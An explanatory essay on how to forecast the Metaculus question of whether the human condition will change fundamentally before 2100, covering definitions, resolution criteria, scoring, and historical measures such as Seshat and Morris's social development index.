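# Forecasting whether the human condition will change fundamentally before 2100

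## What the question asks, and the steps in answering it

*Will the human condition change fundamentally before 2100?*, by the user Jgalt, is question no. 1646 on Metaculus, an online platform where people publish probabilities for future events. The human condition here means the basic circumstances of human life, such as how people get their food, how long they live, how they organise themselves and what they can do to the physical world. A fundamental change is one as deep as the Agricultural Revolution, when people took up farming, or the Industrial Revolution, when they took up machines and fossil fuels. It is a yes-or-no question about whether children born today will grow old in a world that different from ours.

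The standard for a fundamental change comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The question's background text quotes a video in which he suggests that only two events have fundamentally changed the human condition. The first is the Agricultural Revolution, some 10,000 or 12,000 years ago in Mesopotamia, and the second is the Industrial Revolution, which the background text dates to roughly 1760–1840.

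Bostrom put the claim loosely ("You could argue that ..."), and he has counted differently in print. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) lists language, agriculture "and perhaps the Industrial Revolution" as developments that significantly changed the human condition. That list has three items, and he is unsure about the Industrial Revolution, which most people would think the safest choice. "Significantly" is weaker than "fundamentally", so the two statements don't flatly contradict each other, but treating "only two" as an established historical finding gives it more weight than Bostrom did. He also grants in the essay that people can reasonably disagree about which features of human life are fundamental. The claim is best read as using two examples to show how big the next change has to be.

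### What the two revolutions changed

Before farming, people lived as hunter-gatherers in small roaming bands. Bostrom puts their number at about 5 million worldwide. Farming tied them to fields. A field can yield more than the farmer eats, and grain can be stored, so a farming village can feed people who do not farm, such as potters, soldiers, priests and tax collectors. That surplus supported towns and eventually states, which then had strong reason to keep people on the land. In *The Late-Neolithic Multispecies Resettlement Camp*, the political scientist James C. Scott (2011) calls settling people on fixed fields "perhaps the oldest state project", and finds the same aim in colonial and independent, communist and neoliberal governments.

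The population also grew, reaching about 200 million by the year 1 according to Bostrom. That was forty times the figure at the start of farming, or one doubling roughly every 1,500 years. Nobody alive at the time could have noticed growth that slow. Bostrom cites the economist Robert Heilbroner, who observed that the rulers of the first stratified societies recorded visions of triumph and ruin but never the idea that material life might change for the masses, or even for themselves.

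The Industrial Revolution changed the relation between output and population. Average income is output divided by the number of people, so it grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of population. Under farming, the two rates stayed close over the long run because more food meant more surviving children, which left each person with about as much as before. The English economist Thomas Malthus described this trap in 1798, just as Britain was starting to escape it. Once output grew faster than population, average income could keep rising. By Bostrom's figures, world output rose over the twentieth century to about 38 times its starting level and output per person to nearly ten times, which implies that population roughly quadrupled.

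Population was also growing far faster than it ever had under farming. It reached one billion in 1835 and 6.6 billion by the time Bostrom wrote in 2007, doubling roughly every 63 years, and economic output grew even faster. In his later book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that people of earlier epochs might have found it preposterous that the world economy would one day double several times within a single lifespan. The escape from Malthus may not be permanent, though. Bostrom thinks that if social and economic conditions somehow froze as they are, Malthus would be right in the end, because some groups keep having very large families, such as the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect in which the average woman has nine children.

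The two revolutions also happened at very different speeds. A person born in 1760 could see the world change within a lifetime, but a transition as slow as early farming could begin in 2050 and have almost no visible effect by 2100. The two examples establish how deep a change must be to count, but leave open how much of it must have happened by the end of the century.

### How a forecasting platform works

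Anyone with an account can propose a question on Metaculus. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, moderators select and edit the proposals, and once a question opens, the platform strongly discourages changes to its text because people have already made forecasts based on the old wording. Each forecaster enters a probability and may revise it until the question closes. The site's community prediction is the median of these forecasts, with recent ones given more weight. When the outcome is known, an administrator resolves the question and the forecasters receive their scores.

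The administrator follows the resolution criteria, the written rule for declaring a question true, false or void. A void question is either Ambiguous, which means nobody can establish what happened, or annulled. The administrator annuls a question when the facts are clear but the rule does not cover them, or when an assumption behind the question has failed.

Scoring distinguishes forecasting from an opinion poll. One common method gives the forecaster the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. If the event occurs, a forecast of 99 per cent scores about −0.01, a forecast of 10 per cent about −2.3, and a forecast of 1 per cent about −4.6. This rule penalises confident mistakes heavily. It also rewards honesty, because someone who believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance will expect a lower score on average from entering 90 than from entering 70. Over many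 questions, the scores show whose probabilities deserve attention and help forecasters see where they go wrong. For a question about 2100, that feedback is more than seventy years away, a weakness that careful wording cannot fix.

A *threshold* is the value or condition that must be reached for a question to resolve yes. One of the platform's examples is whether Brent crude oil would top $140 a barrel before May 2022. The threshold in that question is $140.

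A *base rate* is how often a kind of event has happened in a set of comparable cases, called the *reference class*. Someone forecasting whether a government will lose the next election might start from how often sitting governments have lost in the same country, in all democracies, or only during recessions. Each reference class gives a different base rate, and the forecaster has to defend the choice before adjusting for anything special about the case. There are at least hundreds of past elections to compare, but only two past fundamental changes in the human condition, or three if language counts.

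A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a proven record of accuracy on short-range forecasting questions. The term comes from the research of the political scientist Philip Tetlock. According to Metaculus, his work found that pooled forecasts could beat those of professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. It is much less clear how far that skill carries over to distant questions. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger from AI. In its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group, all domain experts, put it at 20 per cent. We can't tell which group to believe about the end of the century from a good record on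 questions that resolve within a few years.

### Why the wording decides the answer

The platform defines "before 2100" in Jgalt's title as before 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2100. The only unclear part of the title is "fundamentally".

Suppose two forecasters agree completely about what the world of 2100 may look like. One thinks the internet was a fundamental change in the human condition, while the other thinks it was a large convenience that left people eating, working, ageing and dying much as before. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate this example.

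| What happens before 2100 | Probability both forecasters give | Counts for the first? | Counts for the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing as large as the internet | 5% | no | no |
| Changes as large as the internet, none as deep as farming | 85% | yes | no |
| A change as deep as farming | 10% | yes | yes |
| **Forecast for the question** | | **95%** | **10%** |

In symbols, the forecast is P(yes) = Σ p(w) · c(w), where w runs over the possible futures, p(w) is the probability of each, and c(w) is 1 if that future counts as a fundamental change and 0 if it does not. The two forecasters agree on every p(w) but disagree on c(w) for one future, so no evidence about technology, economics or history will resolve their disagreement.

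Suppose the middle future happens and an administrator rules that it does not count. Under the logarithmic rule, the first forecaster scores about −3.0 and the second about −0.1, though both predicted events equally well. Differing interpretations also make the community prediction less informative. Pooling works because individual errors tend to cancel, but differences in how people interpret the question are not errors of that kind. If about half the crowd reads "fundamentally" one way and half the other, the median depends mostly on which reading has the majority.

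People could reasonably disagree about whether the internet changed the human condition fundamentally. Bostrom writes that literacy, urbanisation, science, communications and media technology, among other things, have transformed the mental life of human beings, so someone who cares most about mental life could make a respectable argument that it did. Someone who cares most about subsistence and lifespan could dismiss that argument. The title also leaves open whether the change has to be for the better. Bostrom counts a radical deterioration in the quality of life, as well as a radical improvement, among the fundamental questions about humanity's future.

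Resolution criteria remove this freedom. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, a shared understanding of what people are predicting and how the platform will score them. It gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question and suggests asking instead about the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050, which is narrower but can be looked up. Even technical terms can be ambiguous. A question about when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition" failed because researchers use the word differently depending on the fusion method and on what they count as energy going in and coming out. "The human condition" is vaguer than "ignition", so a question about it needs even more careful definition.

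Bostrom's two revolutions are of limited help in interpreting the question because they appear in its background text. Administrators normally resolve a question by its criteria alone. They may need the background in rare cases or on older questions, but the criteria override it wherever the two conflict. An archived copy of the question page from about October 2024 shows the title, the tags and the running forecast of 99 per cent yes, but not the resolution criteria. Neither the title nor Bostrom's remark is a safe guide to what would count as a yes, so anyone who wants to cite the 99 per cent should first read the criteria on the live page to find out what event the forecast refers to.

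### The order of the work

A forecaster has to fill in the c column of the table before the p column, which holds the probability. Filling in the c column means replacing "fundamental change in the human condition" with observations that would settle whether such a change has happened.

1. Choose the features of human life that count, such as subsistence, lifespan, social organisation or control over nature.
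2. Find measures for them, preferably ones that reach back far enough to cover both past revolutions.
3. Set a threshold on each measure and back-test it, that is, apply it to past centuries and see whether it picks out the right ones. A rule that misses the Industrial Revolution, or finds a revolution every fifty years, goes back to the first step.
4. Write the resolution criteria, including who decides in 2100 and what happens if the chosen statistics no longer exist.
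5. Estimate a starting probability from the base rate of past revolutions.
6. Extrapolate economic growth as a second and partly independent estimate.
7. Judge the particular routes by which a change could come, of which artificial intelligence is the one that most forecasters now weigh heaviest.
8. Compare the result with other people's forecasts, after checking that they were answering the same question.

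The first four steps mostly require judgement about words and measures, and the rest mostly require judgement about the world. In practice, the two kinds of judgement influence each other. A forecaster who already expects enormous change from AI will be tempted to pick features that AI is likely to alter, and a sceptic will be tempted to pick thresholds that nothing could reach. The easiest way to limit this bias is to fix the rule and test it against the past before estimating the probability.

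## Choosing which features of life count

Food, income, lifespan and power over nature are outward circumstances, which a historian could compare across centuries without knowing how anyone felt. Happiness and suffering belong to inner experience, while biology and cognition belong to human nature. Any of these can change without the others. A cheap drug that ended depression would transform inner experience but might barely change farming or incomes, and a world fifty times richer might be no happier than this one. Whoever writes a forecasting question therefore has to specify which features count before anyone measures them.

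One way to choose features is to take those that have left records. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, an essay that grew out of his work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for measures of well-being or empowerment with decent global estimates going back thousands of years. He settled on physical health, economic well-being, energy use, war-making capacity and political freedom. All five describe outward conditions and leave out happiness, which is hard to avoid with this method because there are no surveys of happiness from most of that period.

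Even among outward circumstances, most of what fills history books probably shouldn't count. *The future will be weirder than that*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines an English person who lives from 1520 to 2020 but experiences the five centuries as five years. During the first "year", England breaks with Rome, reverses that decision twice, and defeats the Spanish Armada. Yet in December this person still reads by candlelight, travels by horse and sends letters, as in January. A question writer who counted political upheaval would find a fundamental change in almost any century.

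### Bostrom's fundamental features and his posthuman list

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom defines his topic as how the fundamental features of the human condition may change or stay constant in the long run. He thinks some features count as fundamental by almost any standard: whether and when Earth-originating life dies out, whether it colonises the galaxy, whether human biology changes enough to make people "posthuman", whether machine intelligence surpasses biological intelligence, whether the population explodes, and whether quality of life radically improves or deteriorates. Forecasts about particular technologies matter to him only to the extent that they bear on these features.

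The list mixes outward circumstances, human nature and inner experience (through quality of life). It also includes things that are not features of anyone's life, such as machines surpassing people in intellect, which could happen in a year when most people's food, health and work stayed the same.

Bostrom then sorts the possible futures into four patterns, which he draws as lines on a chart of technological development over time. A band across the middle represents the human condition, and the area above it represents a posthuman condition.

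- Extinction: humanity dies out, or turns into something too different to count as *Homo sapiens*.
- Recurrent collapse: civilisation keeps falling and rebuilding inside the band. Bostrom doubts that this could go on indefinitely, because the cause would have to bring down every advanced civilisation without ever killing everyone.
- Plateau: technology levels off, either near the present level or well above it but short of a fundamental change. He finds a halt at the present level implausible, partly because growth at the pace of the previous half-century would make the world almost 50 times richer by 2100.
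- Posthumanity: technological development carries civilisation out of the band at the top.

Bostrom's case against humanity staying in the band gets stronger as the period gets longer. If each century brings some chance of extinction or of posthumanity, one of them will probably happen eventually. He was thinking of thousands of years or more, so the argument is much weaker for a forecast that ends in 2100.

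A posthuman condition, as Bostrom defines it, has at least one of these characteristics:

1. There are more than 1 trillion persons.
2. Life expectancy exceeds 500 years.
3. A large share of people have mental abilities that exceed today's human maximum by more than two standard deviations.
4. Most people have near-complete control over their sensory input most of the time.
5. Psychological suffering has become rare.
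6. Some other change has occurred that is comparable in magnitude or profundity to one of the above.

Bostrom is looking for a level of technological or economic development that would radically change the human condition, by whatever means. Nothing on the list requires anyone to alter human nature directly.

A population of one trillion is about 150 times the population when Bostrom wrote, and would take roughly 450 years to reach at the average growth rate since 1835. The lifespan condition is easier to meet than it looks, because statisticians usually calculate life expectancy from current death rates. If the annual risk of death fell to 0.2 per cent at every age, life expectancy would be about 500 years, even if nobody had yet lived past 130. Bostrom notes that people who kept the yearly risk of death they had at age 20 could expect to live for roughly 1,000 years. There is no scale for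 measuring the cognitive condition, because intelligence tests compare people with one another and nobody is above the current maximum.

One technology could meet several conditions together. Bostrom discusses uploading, which means scanning a brain in detail and running the mind as software on a computer. Uploads could copy themselves in minutes or hours, would not age, and could live in virtual surroundings, so he thinks uploading would almost certainly satisfy the conditions on population, lifespan and sensory input. Any one condition is enough for a fundamental change, so this overlap lowers the overall probability. Suppose each of the first five conditions had a 5 per cent chance. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If they all depended on the same breakthrough, it would stay at 5 per cent. The second case is probably much closer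 to the truth.

Neither the Agricultural nor the Industrial Revolution met any of the first five conditions. In Bostrom's discussion of plateaus, a "fundamental alteration of the human condition" marks the border with posthumanity, and a world could grow far richer and then level off without reaching it. In the video quoted on the Metaculus page, two past events already count as fundamental changes to the human condition. These are very different thresholds, and the posthuman list would be far too strict for a question about changes as deep as the Industrial Revolution.

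The open-ended last item leaves room for changes that nobody has foreseen. A scholar in 1700 who listed the possible signs of a coming revolution would probably have left out fossil fuels, and a closed list drawn up today will have similar gaps. The item also covers changes that nobody would welcome. Bostrom suggests that mind-control technology deployed worldwide, or surveillance intensive enough to steer human development, might alter the human condition enough to count as posthuman. If machines surpassed people but the first five conditions remained unmet, machine intelligence could count only under this item.

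With the sixth condition, the definition no longer settles the question by itself. The first five are (mostly) observable tests, but the sixth covers any comparable change, and deciding what is comparable requires the judgement that the tests were supposed to replace. It also lowers the bar to the easiest of the five. If most people in 2100 spend their waking hours in convincing virtual reality, they arguably control nearly all their sensory input, and any other change as profound as good virtual reality would then qualify too. An administrator could easily declare a yes if lifespans reached 500 years, but could hardly ever declare a no without defending an opinion about everything else that had happened. Bostrom concedes the definition's "vagueness and arbitrariness" and excuses it because the rest of his essay is equally schematic. That's fair for an essay, but a forecasting question needs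 either a closed list of conditions or a named judge for the last one.

### Has life changed since Rome?

Users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the future, argued over whether outward circumstances or inner experience should count. The user katydee started the argument in *New vs. Business-as-Usual Future* (2013) by contrasting two pictures of the century to 2113. In the "new" future, some large event alters human experience forever, daily life changes vastly, and later historians consider the century at least as important as the development of agriculture. In the "business-as-usual" future, AI automates more tasks slowly and predictably, wars may happen and nations may collapse, but society changes only superficially. The post suggested that the historical record favours business as usual.

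Another commenter asked why the post mentioned agriculture but not industry. Compared with the Roman Empire, the commenter argued, the world has 20 times the people, 20 times the income per person and three times the life expectancy. Most people can read, and few fear starvation or plague or work long hours in the fields to feed themselves. The commenter argued that farming had done less for the individual, since it didn't raise average wealth and often made people shorter and sicker. The commenter could not find a feature that would make agriculture a fundamental change but not industry.

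katydee's reply was that conditions had stayed more or less the same since Rome, because the improvements meant little in view of the "hedonic treadmill". This is the theory that people soon get used to greater comfort and end up about as happy as before. Agriculture had been only a convenient starting point for "society as we know it". Asked whether safe, cheap drugs that kept people in very good spirits would count as fundamental when all the changes since Rome did not, katydee answered "Certainly." The critic called this concept gerrymandered, meaning that katydee had drawn its borders to keep out huge past changes and let in a fairly natural extension of present biology. Katydee thought that a concept of human experience which included computation and the strength of materials was the gerrymandered one, and there they gave up.

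The treadmill argument is partly right. A post on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) describes how people adapt to the technology of their own time, much as they adapt to deserts or the Arctic. A petrol car would seem miraculous to an ancient Roman, is ordinary to a New Yorker today, and would seem primitive and dirty to someone in twenty-third-century Cairo. Anyone who forgets this will overestimate how much future inventions will add to happiness.

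But getting used to a car is different from getting used to the death of a child. Vaniver, another participant, asked how many of katydee's immediate family had died before katydee turned 18, and how many acquaintances had starved. Another commenter distinguished how bad an experience is from how often it happens. Losing a child to scarlet fever would hurt a parent today as badly as it hurt Darwin, but hardly any parents now go through it or even fear it much. If inner experience includes how often people grieve and are afraid, it has changed a great deal.

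The same commenter was often struck by how familiar people in historical accounts seemed. This is weak evidence, because most people who left detailed accounts of themselves were from the literate few. Vaniver grants that Rome had overweight city-dwellers with desk jobs. Desk workers were a minority then and farmers the majority, and this has since reversed.

Katydee's position is also inconsistent. Katydee says that a nuclear war which destroyed civilisation but left survivors would be a fundamental change, but also that a life in any earlier era would be "generally equivalent" to a modern one. It is hard to argue that losing industry would transform the human condition if gaining it did not. If both of katydee's claims are true, the survivors' grandchildren, farming by hand, would be living a generally equivalent life, and only the deaths and the transition itself could make the war a fundamental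 change.

Some of the critic's claims also need correcting. By Bostrom's figures, world population grew about 33-fold between the year 1 and 2007, which is more than the critic said. The critic also overstated the rise in life expectancy. *Is Our Population Boom Creating a Permanent Underclass?* (2014) quotes a researcher named Stutz, who puts it in the late 20s or early 30s for most people under Roman rule, and Bostrom's world average of 67 is a little over twice that. Finally, the critic assumed "universal Malthusian poverty" before industry, a premise that the history blog post *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) disputes. The post accepts that Malthus's conclusion follows from his assumptions, given unlimited time, but denies that the assumptions generally held at any particular moment, with the Roman Empire as the most notable exception. These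 corrections change the size of the gap between Rome and the present, but none comes close to closing it.

A more serious difficulty is that a list of everything that has risen since Rome is also a selection. An equally long list could be made of things that have stayed the same, such as sleep, jealousy and raising children. The critic's answer was to prefer features that help with prediction. Population, energy use and technology help predict where research or war may be heading, while a concept that leaves them out and changes greatly with one kind of drug helps little. The critic was therefore choosing features for a forecaster, while katydee was choosing them for someone asking what matters in a life.

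When a question uses the two revolutions as its standard, forecasters can check each candidate feature by asking which past changes would have qualified under it.

| Feature chosen | Past changes that qualify |
|---|---|
| How life feels once people have adapted | None since Rome, in katydee's view |
| Welfare of the average person | The Industrial Revolution |
| How people get food, where they live and how they organise themselves | The Agricultural and the Industrial Revolution |
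| What humanity as a whole knows how to do | Both revolutions and perhaps several steps between them |

Muehlhauser, who tracks welfare, sums up recorded history as "Everything was awful for a very long time, and then the industrial revolution happened." He adds that crediting industry with the turn in human welfare around 1800–1870 is common but debatable. The economic historian Brad DeLong, in *The False Calm Before Steam*, quotes two people who look at capability instead. One ranks the earlier steps, from small foraging bands to herding and farming and beyond, far above the Industrial Revolution. The other, the journalist Matthew Yglesias, attributes the flat incomes before industry to the trap Malthus described rather than to a lack of technological progress.

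Adapted happiness can't be the right feature for this question, since neither of the question's own examples would count as a fundamental change by that measure. Using only average welfare would exclude the Agricultural Revolution. Both examples count when judged by subsistence, settlement and social organisation, so these should form the core of the list, with lifespan and income as additions. This choice doesn't settle whether katydee is right about what makes a life good.

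### Who has to be affected, and how

After choosing the features, a forecaster still has to decide whose life has to change, whether an optional change is enough, and whether a change for the worse counts. The probabilities below are invented, and all belong to one forecaster whose beliefs about the future stay the same.

| What happens before 2100 | Probability | When it counts |
|---|---|---|
| No deep change | 50% | Never |
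| Deep outward improvement for most people | 15% | Always |
| The same improvement for a rich minority only | 10% | If the best-off are enough |
| The same improvement on offer to all, but most decline | 5% | If an option is enough |
| Drugs bring lasting contentment, outward life barely changes | 5% | If inner experience counts |
| Global collapse of industrial life | 10% | If collapse counts |
| Human extinction | 5% | If extinction counts |

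On the strictest reading this forecaster should answer 15 per cent, and on the broadest 50 per cent.

Arguments about the past often switch between the average person and the best-off without saying so. In the LessWrong thread, Kaj_Sotala compares an average medieval villager, who knew a few neighbours and inherited a trade, with a resident of a large liberal city who changes careers and can travel the world. The contrast is real, but it is between an ordinary medieval life and a fortunate modern one. Bostrom mostly avoids this problem by defining his posthuman conditions in terms of "a large fraction of the population" or "the majority of people".

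The choice of statistic matters as much as the choice of group. A small minority can raise average income far more than average life expectancy. If 1 per cent of people had a life expectancy of 500 and everyone else one of 80, the average would be about 84. If 99 per cent of people kept today's average income and the remaining 1 per cent earned about 4,900 times as much, the mean would be 50 times today's, but the median (the income of the person in the middle) would not change. Since the question is about the human condition, the median person is the more natural choice. The median person's life is also slower to change. In 1840, at the close of the Industrial Revolution, most of the world still lived by farming.

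### Changes that people could decline

Bostrom points out that people may obtain a capability and not use it. Suppose a treatment that stops ageing is free to all in 2095 and nine people in ten refuse it. Most people's lives would not have changed, even though humanity's power over nature had changed enormously. Tachikoma, a user commenting on the LessWrong post *The other side of the tidal wave*, imagines a more extreme case in which superintelligent AIs leave existing civilisation alone, build a new one in Antarctica or in space, and invite people to join. This case raises the question of whether a transformed world counts as a change in the human condition if it is far away and nobody has to go there.

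Whether a change has to be adopted or only available depends on which features of life count. Power over nature is a capability, so having the option is enough, but subsistence and lifespan describe what actually happens to people, so they change only if people take up the option. Available changes may eventually be adopted anyway, because optional changes often stop being optional. Foragers could at first ignore their farming neighbours, but found it harder once the farmers had taken the best land. There may not be time for this to happen by 2100, so the question writer should say whether adoption or availability decides.

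### Collapse and extinction

Neither Bostrom nor katydee limits fundamental change to improvement. The argument for including collapse is that if leaving the pre-industrial world was a fundamental change, returning to it would be one too. The collapse would have to be worldwide, though. Bostrom observes that all past collapses were local, and that other advanced societies could continue where the failed ones left off.

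A high death toll is not enough either. In *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, Muehlhauser notes that the First World War and the influenza that followed killed 4.1 per cent of the world's population, yet at a glance did not come close to causing a "negative industrial revolution" or knocking humanity off its upward course. Duration matters as well. Bostrom regards a global collapse as potentially recoverable, and a civilisation that fell in 2060 and rebuilt by 2095 would look much the same in 2100 as one that never fell. A writer who includes collapse should therefore require that people's way of life change and stay changed.

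Extinction is harder to classify. It would alter human circumstances more than any other event, but it would leave no human condition to describe. Forecasters also have no incentive to report their true probability of extinction, since nobody would be left to score them. How much the decision to count it affects a forecast depends on how likely extinction is. Among the estimates Bostrom cites, the philosopher John Leslie gives humanity a 30 per cent chance of failing to survive the next five centuries, or about 7 per cent per century if the risk is constant. The astronomer Martin Rees puts the odds of surviving the twenty-first century at no better than 50 per cent. A forecaster who accepted Rees's estimate and counted extinction would put the chance of fundamental change at 50 per cent or more before considering any other kind of change. Bostrom warns that such figures may be too high, because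 scholars who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it.

It seems best to count lasting global collapse as a yes and to ask about extinction separately, so that readers can tell forecasts of abundance from forecasts of extinction. The writer still has to define extinction narrowly, because Bostrom's definition includes humanity turning into one or more new forms of life. Excluding every kind of extinction would therefore exclude the deepest transformation on his list.

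## Measuring complexity, productivity and control over nature

A question writer who has chosen subsistence, settlement and social organisation, with lifespan and income as additions, still needs numbers for them. Scholars have built long series for the complexity of societies, the amount people produce and their control over the physical world, all of which bear on this list. The ideal series would begin before farming, run through the Industrial Revolution and remain meaningful in 2100. Every existing series falls short in some way.

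### Social complexity and the Seshat databank

Social complexity covers a society's size, its layers of authority, the specialisation of its offices and its systems for storing information. An empire with provincial governors, tax records and a standing army is far more complex than a band of thirty foragers who all know one another. In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) used Seshat, a databank of past societies, to examine whether a single number could describe all of these features.

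They divided the world into ten regions and chose three places in each: one where centralised states appeared early, one where they appeared late, and one in between. For each place they listed the polities (independent political units, from villages to empires) that had held it at every century mark. The lists run from the beginnings of farming, which in some places was 9600 BCE, to 1800 or 1900, and include 414 polities. Research assistants coded 51 variables for each polity, and historians and archaeologists checked the coding.

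Turchin and colleagues condensed the 51 variables into nine characteristics. Three are the polity's population, the size of its territory and the population of its largest city. The others are the number of levels in its hierarchies, its professional officials (such as judges, soldiers and bureaucrats), its infrastructure, its writing and record-keeping, the kinds of texts it produced, and the most sophisticated form of money it used.

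To find out whether the nine rise and fall together, they used principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few. Each characteristic first goes onto a common scale, so that all nine have the same average and the same spread. The method then looks for the weighted sum

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

that varies most from polity to polity, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. If the nine characteristics were unrelated, it would capture only a ninth of the variation, or 11 per cent. If they moved in lockstep, it would capture all of it.

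Turchin and colleagues expected to find two components, one for scale and one for everything else, but found only one, which captured 77.2 per cent of the variation. All nine characteristics contributed to it about equally, so a polity's complexity score is in effect the average of its nine standardised scores.

They also tested whether the pattern holds across continents. They set aside one region at a time, fitted equations to the other nine, and used them to predict each characteristic of the missing region's polities from their other characteristics. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. Over all regions, the score was 0.84 for a polity's population and 0.53 for its government. The median score was 0.91 for North America but only 0.08 for Southeast Asia, which had eight polities. Australia and Oceania had only one, so a score there means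 very little.

### Seshat's missing data

Of Seshat's roughly 21,000 data points, 3,700 were missing. Nobody knows, for example, how many ranks of priest most Neolithic villages had. Discarding every polity with a gap would have removed nearly half the sample, so Turchin and colleagues estimated each missing value from the variables they did have and added a random error. They repeated this 20 times to see how much the results varied, and the 77.2 per cent figure moved by only about 0.4 points.

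That small margin is less reassuring than it looks, because all 20 versions assume that poorly documented societies follow the same correlations as well-documented ones. The poorly documented societies are disproportionately small and early, so the results depend most on this assumption in the period when farming began. The cross-continental test can't settle whether the assumption holds, since it used only the polities with complete records.

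Researchers publicly disputed how another paper handled gaps in Seshat's data. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues, including several who worked on the complexity study, reported in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods came after societies had grown large. Bret Beheim and colleagues found that most of the data on such gods were missing, and that the analysis had treated missing values as if the gods were absent. The conclusion depended on that choice, and Whitehouse's team retracted the paper in 2021. The complexity study doesn't have this fault. Turchin and colleagues had warned that replacing "unknown" with "absent" would bias the results.

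Later work supports the main pattern. In *The two types of society*, Miranda and Freeman (2020) applied a different method, cluster analysis, to the same 51 variables and largely reproduced the earlier findings. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* adds that societies first grew in size, then improved their writing and money, and then grew again, a sequence that a single score hides. But *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, counts eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which draw on Seshat. Those six mostly test the method, and an error in Seshat's coding would affect all of them.

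For a question about 2100, the larger problem is Seshat's range. The series runs from the beginning of farming to about the beginning of industrialization, so it doesn't fully cover either the agricultural or the industrial revolution. It is also poorly suited to detecting a third revolution, because most of its variables record whether something exists, such as courts, written records or paid soldiers, and nearly every modern state has them all. A country that replaced all its judges with something more capable would get the same score as before.

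Collapse is also easy to miss. Turchin and colleagues point out that when one large state falls and another immediately takes over the same territory, the decline doesn't show in the data. The sample leaves out polities that formed and ended between two century marks.

### Morris's social development index

The historian Ian Morris built an index that does run through the Industrial Revolution. Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, wanted to explain why the West came to dominate the world, and defined social development as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment and get things done. He scores it on four traits:

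- energy capture, meaning all the food, fuel and raw materials that people take from the environment, per person per day
- organisation, for which the size of the largest city stands in
- war-making capacity
- information technology

Whichever society had the highest value on a trait in the year 2000 gets 250 points for it, and everyone else gets points in proportion:

points = 250 × (the society's value ÷ the highest value in 2000)

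In 2000, the United States captured about 230,000 kilocalories of energy per person per day and scored 250 points for it. Japan captured 104,000 and scored 113. The most a society could score in total that year was 1,000 points, but Morris sets no maximum for later years.

He scores only the most developed part of the West and of the East at each date, which he calls their cores. The Western core begins in south-west Asia, moves to Italy for the Roman centuries and ends up in North America. This suits a comparison of leading powers but says little about the median person. His energy figures for the Western core include these:

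| Date | Kilocalories per person per day | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4,000 | 4.4 |
| 8000 BCE | 6,000 | 6.5 |
| 4000 BCE | 10,000 | 10.9 |
| 1 CE | 31,000 | 33.8 |
| 700 CE | 25,000 | 27.2 |
| 1800 | 38,000 | 41.4 |
| 1900 | 92,000 | 100.3 |
| 2000 | 230,000 | 250.0 |

The Industrial Revolution shows clearly in this column, as energy capture rose sixfold in two centuries. The Agricultural Revolution is much harder to see. Energy capture took about 6,000 years to double after 10,000 BCE, then tripled between 4000 BCE and 1 CE, as cities and empires grew. Judged by this column alone, the rise of Rome might well look more like a revolution than the start of farming does.

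The early figures are educated guesses. Usable statistics go back to the early nineteenth century in the West but cover only part of the twentieth in the East. For earlier periods, Morris starts with a diagram that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in 1971 without sources, and adjusts it with evidence from crops, houses, trade and pollution trapped in ice. He says that the scores contain mistakes and that the useful question is how wrong they are. In his table, 29,000 kilocalories scores 31.60 points in the year 300 but 31.06 in 1600, a harmless slip that shows the second decimal place means little.

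War-making is the trait measured least reliably. Morris compares armies across thousands of years partly by using rules devised for war games, and he accepts that the leap between 1900 and 2000 was so large that it is difficult to measure. Errors barely affect the early totals, because he gives no army before 1600 even 0.2 points. The index therefore mostly reflects energy and city size before modern times.

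After 1900 the balance reverses. According to Morris, the largest city grew fourfold in the twentieth century, war-making capacity fiftyfold and information technology eightyfold. A society that led on all four traits would have had roughly 170 points in 1900 and 1,000 in 2000, with war-making capacity and information technology accounting for about 490 of the 830 points gained. Giving each trait the same maximum in 2000 lets the fastest-growing traits dominate all later change, even though it weights the traits equally in that year.

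### Five thousand points and a city of 100 million

Morris expects both East and West to reach at least 5,000 points by 2100. The gain would be four times the total gain since the Ice Age, but growth would not have to speed up. The leading score grew nearly sixfold in the twentieth century, and at the same rate it would reach about 5,900 by 2100.

The forecast depends on whether one extrapolates the total or its individual traits. If each trait repeated its own twentieth-century growth, the total would reach about 34,000 points, of which information technology would supply 20,000 and energy 625. Nothing in the history of the index favours one calculation over the other. A total of 5,000 could therefore describe a world of enormous cities and abundant energy, or one much like today's with far better computers.

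City size is the easiest of Morris's four traits to compare with other forecasts. Tokyo, the largest city in 2000, had about 27 million people by his count. If all four traits grew fivefold, the largest city of 2100 would have about 135 million. Metaculus has taken forecasts since 2018 on whether any city will have more than 100 million inhabitants by 2100. In October 2025 the community prediction, from 215 people, was 54 per cent, even though 100 million is about a quarter less than an even fivefold rise would require. This doesn't contradict Morris, whose total can reach 5,000 without a city of 135 million, but it is a reason to doubt that all four traits will rise together.

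The answer also depends on where the city's boundary is drawn. In 2025 the United Nations applied a single definition of a city, based on population density, to every country. Under that definition, Jakarta was the largest city in the world, with about 42 million people, though earlier counts had placed it far below Tokyo. Redrawing a boundary could bring a city much closer to 100 million people without any change in where people live.

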